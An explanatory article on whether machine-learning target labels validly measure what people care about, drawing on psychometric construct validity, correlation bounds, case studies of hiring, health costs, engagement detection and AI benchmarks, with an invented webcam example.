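# Is a model's target label a valid proxy for what we want to know? Coding tests, movie reviews, smiles and gait

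## What a target label is, and why accuracy cannot show that it is valid

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called a model, learns to predict answers from examples that already have them. Each example pairs an input, such as the text of a movie review, with a target label, the value somebody recorded for it, such as "4 stars". The model is adjusted until its predictions come close to the labels. Spam filters and credit scores work this way. But the people who use a model often care about something the label only stands for. A company that predicts who will pass a coding test wants good programmers, but a pass only records how somebody did on one test. Psychologists were studying whether measurements like this support the claims people make with them well before machine learning became common.

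The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, shows how completely learning depends on the label. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how the machine read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors and sorted them into two classes. Whenever it put an image in the wrong class, meaning only that its output differed from the label, it changed the weights it gave to the pixels. Modern models are far larger, but training still reduces the average penalty for mismatches between prediction and label.

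A model could do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers keep some examples back and test the model on those. Accuracy on this held-out data is the share of predictions that match the labels. For labels on a scale, developers may instead report the correlation between prediction and label. Good held-out accuracy means the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new cases of the same kind. But the test only compares predictions with labels, and developers could run the same procedure with a different set of labels.

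### Labels and what they stand for

Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for people learning to build models, distinguishes direct labels from proxy labels. Suppose a shop wants to send helmet coupons to people who own a bicycle. A column headed "bicycle owner" would be a direct label, because it records exactly what the shop wants to predict. A subscription to a cycling magazine would be a proxy label, because it is similar to owning a bicycle but not the same. A recent bicycle purchase is a better proxy, but still imperfect, because some people buy bicycles as gifts. The lesson advises using a direct label when the data contain one, and otherwise checking carefully how closely the proxy matches what it replaces.

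Bicycle ownership is easy to check, because the shop could phone its customers and ask. Ability, taste, happiness and intent are harder to check. The quantity of interest is the trait, state or outcome that the user wants to know, and when nobody can observe it directly, measurement researchers call it a construct. A proxy is anything on record that stands in for it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates constructs that are unobservable in principle from quantities that people could measure but in practice don't. Its example of the first is true criminal behavior, for which courts have records of re-arrest. Its example of the second is a detailed assessment of each patient's health needs, for which health systems often substitute the cost of care. More spending could therefore produce a better label for health need, but not a complete record of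 the crimes people committed.

The modern treatment of the problem comes from psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed an idea from an American Psychological Association committee that had been working out what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. The familiar method was to correlate the test with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the tester cared about. That method suits an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks, because the employer needs to know only whether the score predicts something useful at work.

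The method works poorly when the criterion is itself doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are "compulsively rigid". The psychologist uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient doesn't count dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easygoing but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which helped to tip the rating. Straightening a blotter doesn't seem to be better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that when no criterion is fully adequate, a tester has to ask which underlying attribute best explains the whole pattern of results. They called this construct validation. In a machine-learning project, the psychiatrist's rating would be the target label, and many developers would call it "ground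 truth".

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought this way of thinking to machine learning. They objected that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing, and so cannot ask whether the two match. For example, some American programs that give extra help to patients with complex health problems select them with models that predict the cost of care, and use that cost as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for help were Black. A model like this can predict costs very well and still direct help to the wrong people.

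### A steady reading and a correct one

We judge a label mainly by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports treating the label as a measure of the quantity of interest, for a stated use.

The usual example of a reliable but invalid measurement is a bathroom scale. Navarro and Foxcroft point out in *Assessing the reliability of a measurement* that if you step on and off the scale while holding a sack of potatoes, it will show the same wrong weight every time. Reliability is still necessary, because a label that changes at random from one occasion to the next can't closely track anything, but it isn't enough to make a label valid.

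Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a passage from a statistics textbook, splits the error into parts:

measured value = true value + bias + random error

Suppose a rusty scale reads 3 pounds too high and also sticks. A person who weighs 130 pounds steps on it three times and gets 132, 134 and 131.5. The 3 pounds are bias, and the scatter around 133 is random error. The textbook uses the word "invalid" more strictly than Navarro and Foxcroft do. It counts even a biased or unreliable scale as a valid instrument for weight, because the scale responds to weight. Its example of real invalidity is skull volume as a measure of intelligence. The 19th-century surgeon Paul Broca found the volume by filling skulls with lead shot and weighing the shot. His measurements were quite reliable, but they turned out to have no relation to intelligence. Someone who knows about the scale's bias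 can subtract 3 pounds, but no correction will turn skull volume into a measure of intelligence. It helps to ask early which of these two problems a doubtful label has.

Most of the disagreement over the word "valid" disappears once it is clear what the label will be used for. Someone who holds the same sack of potatoes every morning can't tell how much it weighs, but can tell whether any potatoes are missing. According to the chapter *Validity* in the American professional standards for testing, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, and the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" is incorrect. So we can't say whether a label is valid until we know what someone wants to conclude from it. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree.

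### Four cases

The cases below differ in whether evidence such as a test or a smile is the model's input or its target label. The difference is easy to miss in conversation, because people talk in the same way about judging ability by a test and happiness by a smile.

| Input | Recorded label | Quantity of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a job candidate wrote | "Passed the test" | Ability as a programmer |
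| Text of a movie review | "4 stars" | The reviewer's taste in movies |
| Picture of a face, perhaps smiling | "Happy", as judged by a person | Whether the person in the picture is happy |
| Recording of someone's walk (gait) | "Hostile", from an observer or a staged scenario | Whether the walker intends harm |

The coding-test result and the review score are labels, but a smile and a gait are inputs, and a camera that records them does not record "happy" or "hostile". Somebody has to add those labels, often by looking at the picture and giving an opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats this kind of labeling as a measurement, in which every label mixes the property of interest with cognitive, contextual and social influences on the person who assigns it. Researchers can also ask an actor to walk as if angry. The label "hostile" then records the instruction to the actor,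 who may not feel angry.

### Two places where the inference can break

To draw a conclusion about the trait, a study needs both a label that records the trait and an input that carries information about it, and it can have either one without the other.

If passing a coding test mostly reflects practice with puzzle questions, the label is weak, even if the candidate's code contains plenty of evidence about ability. A better label would let a model use that evidence. But if the way people walk contains no trace of whether they intend harm, the input is empty, and even a perfect record of who intended harm would not help. Researchers would then need to find a different input or drop the project.

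Held-out accuracy can show that an input is uninformative, but only if the label is sound. If a person's walk reveals nothing about their intent, a model trained to predict true intent from walks will do no better on new cases than someone who ignores the walk. A weak label is worst when it comes from the input itself. A rater looks at a photograph, notices the upturned mouth and writes "happy". A model trained on thousands of such ratings learns to associate upturned mouths with the word "happy", and it may reach very high accuracy on new photographs even though nobody found out how the people in any of the photographs felt.

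### What a high score leaves open

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together in perfect proportion, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises. Suppose a model's predictions correlate 0.9 with the label, which most developers would be pleased with, and the label correlates 0.3 with the trait. The correlation between the predictions and the trait can then be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69, so it can be negative even though the other two correlations are positive.

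The essay *When is correlation transitive* gives the formula and a short proof. Write r₁ for the correlation between predictions and label, and r₂ for the correlation between label and trait. The correlation between predictions and trait then lies within

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

To see why, split the predictions into a part that moves exactly with the label and a leftover part that has no correlation with it. Split the trait in the same way. The parts that move with the label contribute r₁ times r₂, here 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The leftovers contribute the square root, here about 0.416, multiplied by their own correlation with each other. That last correlation could be anything from −1 to 1, which produces the two ends of the range. (The limits also hold for pass/fail labels written as 1 and 0, though the extreme values may then be out of reach.)

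The answer is exactly 0.27 only if whatever the predictions contain beyond the label is uncorrelated with whatever the trait contains beyond the label. The essay also shows that 0.27 is the average over all possible arrangements, so it is a fair guess if we know only the two correlations. The training data can't confirm it, because the trait isn't in the data.

Real data can fall at the negative end of the range. A column on Good Morning America's website retells an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in *The American Statistician* in 2001. Among New York Yankees with more than 300 at-bats, players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs. Yet players who hit more triples did not tend to hit more home runs. A plausible reason is that triples depend on speed and home runs depend on power, while the count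 of base hits includes both kinds of hit.

At the other end, 0.69 is well above the label's own 0.3, so a model could in principle follow the trait better than the label it learned from. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar "bootstraps" effect. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and in time the thermometer replaced touch as the standard. Agreement with touch could never have shown that the thermometer was better. That took other evidence, such as the nearly constant melting points it gave for samples of the same material. A developer who hopes that a model has improved on its label also needs evidence other than agreement with that label.

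We can split the label into the part that follows the trait and everything else it picks up, such as practice, mood or the raters' habits. With the same numbers, predictions that correlate 0.9 with the label must correlate between 0.73 and 0.99 with the second part. Even if the predictions follow the trait as closely as these numbers allow, the model has learned more about the second part than about the trait.

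Higher accuracy doesn't fix this. If r₁ rises to 0.99 while r₂ stays at 0.3, the possible correlation between the predictions and the trait narrows to between 0.16 and 0.43. Predictions that matched the label perfectly would correlate with the trait at exactly 0.3. Improving the label helps far more. If both correlations are 0.9, the predictions must correlate at least 0.62 with the trait. When a model's predictions correlate 0.9 with its label, the label must correlate more than about 0.44 with the trait to guarantee even a positive correlation between the predictions and the trait.

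Standard practice is to report r₁, usually without measuring r₂. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that a model can therefore pass ordinary evaluation by predicting the proxy accurately, even if it is invalid for the intended target. One of her examples is a system that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to flag fraudulent benefit claims. The label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. A model could be very good at finding inaccurate claims and still provide no information about who meant to cheat. Likewise, under the testing standards, a strong correlation between a hiring test and a criterion does not ordinarily justify the test, because the employer should also ask whether the criterion is meaningful.

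Pursuing accuracy can lead developers to choose a worse label. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. They found that practitioners work mostly with whatever data they have, and weigh validity against simplicity, cost, ease of reuse and how well a model can predict the label. When one label proves hard to predict, they sometimes swap it for another. A team that tries several labels and keeps the one its model predicts best is selecting for a high r₁. This does nothing to raise r₂, and if the chosen label is easier to predict because it leaves out the difficult part of the trait, r₂ will fall.

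## Stating the quantity of interest and tracing how the label was made

Words like "ability", "need" and "engagement" each cover several things, and a label can be good for one of them and useless for another. The first step, before any statistics, is therefore to write down the claim that the model's output should support. The second is to find out how the label got into the data, mostly by asking people.

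### Writing the claim

The claim should name the people the model will judge, what it will predict about them, the time the prediction refers to, and the decision somebody will use it to make. "Our model detects celiac disease" states only what the model predicts. A complete claim would be "Among all the adults who visit this general clinic, the model identifies those who have celiac disease now, so that a doctor can decide whom to test."

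*Measurement as Bricolage*, an interview study by Guerdan and colleagues, describes a data scientist who was building a model much like this one. The first version predicted test results accurately. Then the data scientist realized that only patients who already looked sick to their doctors had been tested, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The team found no workaround and dropped the project. Writing down a claim that began "among all the adults who visit" would probably have exposed the problem before anyone trained a model.

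The quantity a model predicts about people also needs more than a one-word description. American courts use "risk" scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, these tools aim to predict whether a defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. These are different outcomes, and a defendant who is likely to forget a court date may need only a reminder.

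A developer of an online math platform told the interviewers that the right period for measuring results depends on the change under study. After a large revision of the lessons, it made sense to look at end-of-year results. A small change to one lesson was likely to affect only the results for that lesson, or for a single question.

The quantity of interest can depend on a decision that is easy to leave out of its description. A school that wants to offer tutoring needs to know which students would fail without it. A bank needs to know which applicants would default if they got the loan. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call the school's situation selective intervention and the bank's selective opportunity. In both, the quantity of interest is what would happen under one particular decision, but the phrases "risk of failing" and "risk of default" don't specify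 that decision.

The decision also determines how good the label has to be. The math-platform developer accepted a rough label for reading ability because it would only guide revisions to the lessons, but thought university admissions might require a stricter standard.

### Tracing the label

The second step is to take a few rows of the data and work out how each label got there. Five questions cover most of it:

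1. Who or what recorded the label?
2. What could they see when they recorded it?
3. Who never got a label?
4. What else could produce the same label?
5. Did the decision itself change the outcome?

The first two often require talking to people. While building an automatic essay scorer, a director of data science at an education company printed out student essays, gave them to former teachers on staff, and asked why the rater had given each score. This is slow, but it shows what raters reward, which may differ from the written scoring guide.

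The third question is harder because it concerns people who aren't in the data. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two examples. A lender must make a loan to find out whether the borrower repays it, and an employer must hire a candidate to see how well they work.

The fourth question matters when length of stay in a hospital is the label for how sick a patient is. One of the interviewed data scientists pointed out that a patient might spend 12 hours in the emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. The fifth question matters when medical costs are the label for medical need, because enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise costs while improving health.

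### Guerdan and colleagues' causal diagram

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues organize these problems with a causal diagram, in which each circle stands for a quantity and an arrow from one circle to another means that the first affects the second. Arrows run to the decision from the model's inputs, such as medical records, and from whatever else the human decision-maker sees, such as a new test result or something a caller said on the phone. Arrows also run from the decision to the quantity of interest and to the label, because treatment can change both a patient's health and what the hospital writes down. The last arrow, from the quantity of interest to the label, represents measurement.

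The lines between the inputs and the outcomes have no arrowheads because the direction of causation varies. A patient's habits may cause a disease, but the disease may also be the reason for many of the entries in the medical record. The training data normally contain the inputs, the past decisions and the labels. They lack the quantity of interest and often the other things the human saw.

Guerdan and colleagues then identify five ways in which a label can go wrong. One is measurement error, a systematic difference between the label and the quantity of interest, as can occur when a manager's review stands in for job performance. Measurement error can happen in any project, but the other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it.

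A numerical example shows the effect of the intervention. Suppose 100 students have poor attendance, and all of them would fail without help. The school tutors 80 of them, and 60 of those pass. The records now contain 60 passes and 40 failures, so a model trained on them will predict a 40% risk of failure for similar students. That forecast is good as long as the school keeps tutoring the same share of them. But the school wanted to know who would fail without tutoring, which is all of them. If it treats 40% as a moderate risk and gives the tutoring places to other students, it will take help away from students who were benefiting from it.

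The remaining three problems are selective labels, selection bias and confounding, and a bank can have all three at once. Its labels are selective because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The missing labels would do little harm if the bank approved loans by lottery, because the borrowers would resemble the other applicants. Selection bias arises when the bank's choices make the two groups differ. If it mostly turns down people with low incomes, for example, the model will have few examples of such people and may perform poorly on them.

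Confounding occurs when the lending decision also depended on something that affects repayment but isn't in the data. For example, a loan officer might reject almost everyone with a thin credit history but approve a few who explain their circumstances convincingly in an interview. If those few repay, a model that uses only the credit files will rate applicants with thin histories as safe. More data from the same bank won't help, and standard causal inference methods can't fully correct for the confounding either.

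One use of the diagram is to show which worries a project can drop. When people assign labels by looking at something, such as a photograph of a smile, the label doesn't change how the person in the photograph felt, so the main worry is measurement error. It still matters whose photographs the developers collected. A company that uses job performance as a label for its applicants has to consider all five problems. The diagram doesn't cover repeated rounds of decisions, in which the bank's choices this year become its training data next year, and it doesn't show how large an error is.

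Guerdan and colleagues also divide model building into a measurement step and a prediction step. In the measurement step, developers choose a rule that turns recorded data into a label. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that label. Held-out data can test only the prediction step. Every project has a measurement rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Someone who trains on a column from the database has assumed that the label equals the quantity of interest.

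This assumption is common in research. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on how people make decisions with help from a model. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as the quantity of interest, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. This setup is sometimes fine, as in one experiment where people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, because their guesses don't change the right answer. But results from such experiments may not carry over to decisions in a child-welfare office.

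The Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, is a quick way to find weak measurement rules. You imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, then consider what would still worry you. Most of the remaining worries will concern the label, because the model makes no prediction errors.

### Three questions about the input and the label

Tracing can show where a label came from and still leave open whether the input has anything to do with the trait. Three more questions help to expose an association that only looks valid:

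- Can someone have the trait without the label, or the label without the trait?
- Why should this input carry information about this trait?
- Did the labeller see only what the model sees?

Consider an invented product. A company sells universities a model that watches students through their webcams during recorded lectures and scores their "engagement" from 0 to 3 every ten seconds. The company hired people to watch clips of students' faces and score them, and the model predicts those scores very well on new clips. (In the EU the product might be illegal. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's page on the EU's AI Act, lists a system that monitors students' attention as an example of banned emotion recognition.)

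The company first has to state its claim, which might be "While a student watches a recorded lecture at home, the score shows whether the student is thinking about the material in each ten-second stretch, so that the lecturer can decide what to explain again." Stating it already means choosing a kind of engagement, because education researchers distinguish behavioral engagement, such as being on task, from emotional reactions and from mental effort. Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022) reviewed 30 datasets for models of this kind in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement*. Most treated engagement as a single thing without saying which components they meant, and very few used a scale that psychologists had validated. In one dataset, the raters got no guidance on what "engagement" meant.

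*EduGage* (2026), a dataset for measuring engagement in video learning, points out that a learner may look attentive while daydreaming, or show little outward activity while working through something difficult. A student's label can therefore differ from their actual engagement in either direction. Some mismatches are tolerable in any label, but it matters how common they are and whether they fall mostly on certain students, such as those with less expressive faces, whom the model would then consistently mark as bored.

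The second question is whether a mechanism links what we want to know to what the camera shows. For behavior there is a reasonable one, since a student who has left the room can't be watching and the camera will show an empty chair. For mental effort the mechanism is weaker. People sometimes frown or stare when they concentrate, but they also do so when they are tired or reading a message. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026), a systematic review, reports that there is still no objective and reliable behavioral or brain measure that identifies mind wandering with certainty, so researchers have to rely on learners' self-reports. Faces may still be informative, but the company can't assume that they are.

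The third question reveals the most serious problem here. Both the raters and the model see only the students' faces. Real datasets have the same problem. *Prediction and Localization of Student Engagement in the Wild* (2018) had five annotators rate "perceived engagement" from facial expressions with the sound off, then averaged and rounded their ratings to produce what it called the ground truth. It also checked how well the annotators agreed, but that tests only the label's reliability.

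Labels from the students themselves would add new information. For *DIPSER* (2025), a dataset of students attending in person, four experts and the student each rated the student's attention and emotions. But if a student's own labels contained fewer than three changes in attention or emotion, the researchers had the student label the session again until there were at least three. A student who had been steadily attentive would have had to report changes that didn't happen.

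Self-reports also have more ordinary weaknesses. Interrupting students to ask whether they are paying attention can break their concentration, and asking them afterwards relies on memory. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using observers and self-reports together. They also warn against training a model on video when the labels come from questionnaires that students fill in afterwards. The warning makes sense on timing, because one answer about a whole session can't show what happened in a particular ten seconds. But the company needs a label from outside the video to find out whether the video contains anything about thinking. Asking students a brief question at random moments would be a better compromise, even if it made the model's accuracy look much worse.

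The company could also claim only that the student is at the desk and facing the screen. Raters can see this and a camera can record it, and the existing labels might be good enough to support that claim. The lecturer would have to decide whether this smaller claim is useful.

### How people choose labels in practice

Few teams work through these steps in order. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare for about an hour each between September and December 2023. Participants described past projects and then worked on a made-up one. The researchers found that participants used five tactics. They call this way of working bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

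| Tactic | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a label from earlier projects | A college grade average above 3.0, for admissions |
| Composing | Combines several records into one label | "Work ethic" as the gap between a student's actual grades and the grades that test scores predict |
| Swapping | Replaces the label with another | Kidney problems instead of heart problems, for complications of diabetes |
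| Bridging | Uses a cheap label and checks it against a better, scarcer one | Performance in an early lesson, for reading ability, checked against test scores from a few schools |
| Refining | Adjusts the rules that define the label | Definitions of pet diseases, revised 20 to 30 times with clinicians |

Some of this work is good, because bridging includes a check against something better and refining requires someone to look at individual cases. The data scientist who worked on pet diseases would accept about 10% wrong labels, which may be fine if the errors aren't concentrated in one kind of animal.

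The "work ethic" label is more doubtful. While teaching freshmen, its inventor noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions also matched who stayed in college and graduated. But a student who is ill or has a night job can also get lower grades than their test scores suggest, and may also drop out, so students can easily be labeled as having a low work ethic when they don't.

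The diabetes project fails a version of the third question. The data scientist found heart problems hard to predict and switched to kidney problems, which were strongly related to the blood and urine markers (or similar measurements) available as inputs. But the definition of kidney problems relied on closely related markers, so the model was partly predicting its own inputs. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more if the model were meant for use in a clinic.

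Participants were much stricter about prediction than about validity. One would pursue a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7, meaning that if you pick one person with the label and one without it at random, the model gives the first a higher score 70% of the time. No one had a comparable cutoff for validity, which is harder to put into one number. In several projects the standard for validity slipped as the work went on, which the researchers call standard erosion. Colleagues can contribute to it. One participant tried to measure student engagement by combining several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted the result whenever it contradicted their beliefs about a new feature. The participant went back to a single outcome seen as "hard data", even though they thought the combined measure was more valid.

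The 15 participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their own projects, so the study can't show how common each habit is. Its advice is still sensible. Guerdan and colleagues advise teams against fixing the label before they see any data, because people often discover problems only by working with the data. They suggest setting minimum standards for validity and the other criteria at the start. A written claim fits well with this advice if the team rewrites it whenever the label changes. Swapping heart problems for kidney problems may be reasonable, but the team should then stop saying that the model predicts "complications of diabetes".

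### An experiment on choosing labels

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested whether seeing accuracy figures causes people to choose worse labels, which interviews can't show. Their participants were 48 students in science and technical subjects who had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. The students chose labels for two models, one to find students whose mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic and one to find those whose academic performance had. For each model they had ten yes/no survey answers and could use one alone or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. The answers for mental health ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent handwashing.

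Software trained a model on each label a participant tried and reported the model's performance, mainly its sensitivity, which is the share of people with the label that the model finds. Each participant used two of the software's four versions, so 24 people used each version. One version gave no recommendations. Another ranked labels by the model's performance, a third ranked them by relevance to the goal, and the fourth recommended labels with the best combinations of the two. Only the last two displayed a relevance score, which a language model calculated from how similar the label's wording was to the goal's.

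People who explored freely or saw the performance ranking chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen by people using the two versions with relevance scores. The differences in relevance were large, with effect sizes between 1.14 and 1.34. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about as much as individual choices typically vary around their own average. The free explorers tended to start with relevant labels and move toward ones with better performance figures. Participants using each of the four versions called their final choice "moderately relevant" on average, and the groups were about equally satisfied and confident. Asking a team whether its label is relevant may therefore reveal very little.

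These numbers probably overstate the effect. Guo and colleagues measured relevance with the same text-similarity score that two of the versions displayed, so people who followed the displayed score were bound to do well. When the researchers used participants' own comparisons of the labels instead, the pattern remained, but the reported effect sizes fell to between 0.75 and 0.84. The difference between free exploration and the combined recommendations was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066). The evidence that a performance ranking leads people to choose less relevant labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so when exploring freely.

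Guo and colleagues also designed the task so that relevance and performance conflicted. For academic performance, they reused the mental-health data under different names, giving the most relevant name to the label that was hardest to predict. The experiment shows what people do when relevant labels are hard to predict, but not how often that happens. The participants were students who had an hour for the task. Professionals who know their field might be less swayed by the performance figures, or find the relevance score less useful.

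Showing a relevance score next to the performance figures seems worth trying, since it takes little effort and most participants who used the combined version preferred it. But a score based on wording can't replace tracing how the label was made. The webcam company's column of ratings would get a nearly perfect score if its heading were "student engagement", even though the raters had only looked at faces.

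## Testing a label against repeats, other measures and later outcomes

Tracing a label usually leaves a team with doubts about it, many of which can be checked with data. Five tests address most of these. The quickest, measuring the same people twice, can be done in an afternoon, while others depend on outcomes that may take years. No test proves that a label is valid, but each can reveal a fault that high accuracy would hide.

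### Repeating the measurement

If you measure the same people twice, the correlation between the two sets of results estimates the label's reliability. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, credit the idea to Charles Spearman, a psychologist who in 1904 treated every measurement as a true score plus a random error. Two measurements of one person share the true score but have separate errors. If the errors are about equally large, the correlation shows what share of the variance in the results comes from true scores. ("True score" only means the average that endless repeats would give.)

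Random error also weakens the label's correlation with everything else, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose programming skill correlates 0.6 with performance at work. A company measures skill with a test that has a reliability of 0.8, and performance with managers' ratings that have a reliability of 0.5. It will observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38 between the test scores and the ratings. The errors in the test are unrelated to the errors in the ratings, so they add scatter to each measure without making the two rise and fall together. This lowers the correlation, which measures shared movement relative to scatter.

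Dividing an observed correlation by the same square root estimates the true correlation. Spearman found that measures of "mental character" correlated 0.52 between brothers, and the correction raised this to 0.81. Schumacker warns in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve the measurements themselves, and that a corrected value above 1 means the errors weren't random. The company in the example has to choose people by their actual test scores, errors included, so it should correct only for the managers' unreliability. The estimated correlation between its test scores and true performance is then 0.38 / √0.5, or about 0.54.

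A label's correlation with the trait can't exceed the square root of the label's reliability, so a label with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate with the trait at 0.71 at most. The same limit should apply to the correlation between a model's predictions and the label. If that correlation is 0.85, some of what looked like random error must be predictable from the input. For example, the model may have learned that one rater gives low scores to people who wear glasses.

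Unreliable labels mislead most at the extremes. Revelle and Condon give an example from baseball. The mean batting average is about .260, and its year-to-year reliability is about 0.38. A player who hits .343 one year should expect to hit about .291 the next, because an exceptional year usually includes some luck. Likewise, if a team labels the top scorers on a single test "excellent", many of them will be people who scored higher than they usually would.

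Having two raters score the same photograph can show how much raters differ, but the team needs a second photograph to check whether the first caught an unusual moment. Some changes between repeats aren't errors. A mood that passes in an hour is noise to someone studying personality, but someone studying emotion wants to measure it.

A label may be consistent across repeated ratings and still be wrong. If every rater mistakes a frown of concentration for boredom, the raters will agree closely on the wrong label.

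### Comparing several traits and several methods

A team can learn more by measuring the same trait in a different way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Agreement between different measures of the same trait is convergent evidence. A measure should also correlate more strongly with other measures of its own trait than with measures of other traits, and this is discriminant evidence. To collect both kinds, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

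The invented webcam company could have raters score mental effort and enjoyment from students' faces, and could also ask the students brief questions about both at random moments. In the invented results below, reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Effort, raters | Enjoyment, raters | Effort, students | Enjoyment, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, raters | (0.85) | | | |
| Enjoyment, raters | 0.70 | (0.82) | | |
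| Effort, students | 0.25 | 0.22 | (0.70) | |
| Enjoyment, students | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a table:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree well enough to be worth pursuing. Here the correlation is 0.45 for enjoyment but only 0.25 for effort.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither a trait nor a method, which are 0.20 and 0.22. Enjoyment passes easily and effort barely does.
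3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.70 for the raters and 0.30 for the students. Effort fails both comparisons, and enjoyment fails the one with the raters.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Two traits have only one relationship, so this check needs at least three.

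The most worrying number in the table is the 0.70 correlation between the raters' scores for effort and their scores for enjoyment. It is almost as high as the correlation expected between two rounds of effort scores. In the students' own reports, the link between effort and enjoyment is much weaker. The raters probably formed one general impression of each face and used it for both scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite E. L. Thorndike, who in 1920 thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices.

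Real tables can look worse than the invented one. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated 0.74. The honesty ratings correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Three subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but its vocabulary subtest correlated 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test. There was no sign that the test measured anything separate from general mental ability.

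These tables show that measures disagree, but not which one is wrong. In the invented study, for example, the students might be poor judges of their own effort. Agreement can also mislead if the methods share a fault. Two questionnaires might agree because people want to look good on both. A team can rule out only the rival traits it measured.

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should set out how a capability relates to others before they design a test of it. Psychologists expect reasoning to correlate with working memory, for instance, so a moderate correlation between tests of the two is no reason to reject either test. Without a stated expectation, a team could present almost any correlation as evidence that its test is valid.

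### The same checks on AI benchmarks

Developers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People read a benchmark score as a measure of "reasoning" or "bias", much as they read a test result as a measure of ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether such labels are accurate. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, then compared how they ranked the models. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

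Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same type, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

The capability benchmarks did worse on the discriminant check. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with each other, so the two names may not refer to separable abilities. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (the reported coefficients were 0.275 and 0.138). As with the webcam raters, the method of measurement explained more than the trait did.

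The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score may measure reasoning instead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

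Weak agreement doesn't always mean bad measurement. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that needn't correlate with each other, and a concept like bias may also have several parts. General ability complicates the discriminant results, because a stronger model tends to do better on most tasks. Desai and colleagues didn't remove this common factor, so their results give more reason to doubt particular names, such as BBQ's, than to conclude that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing.

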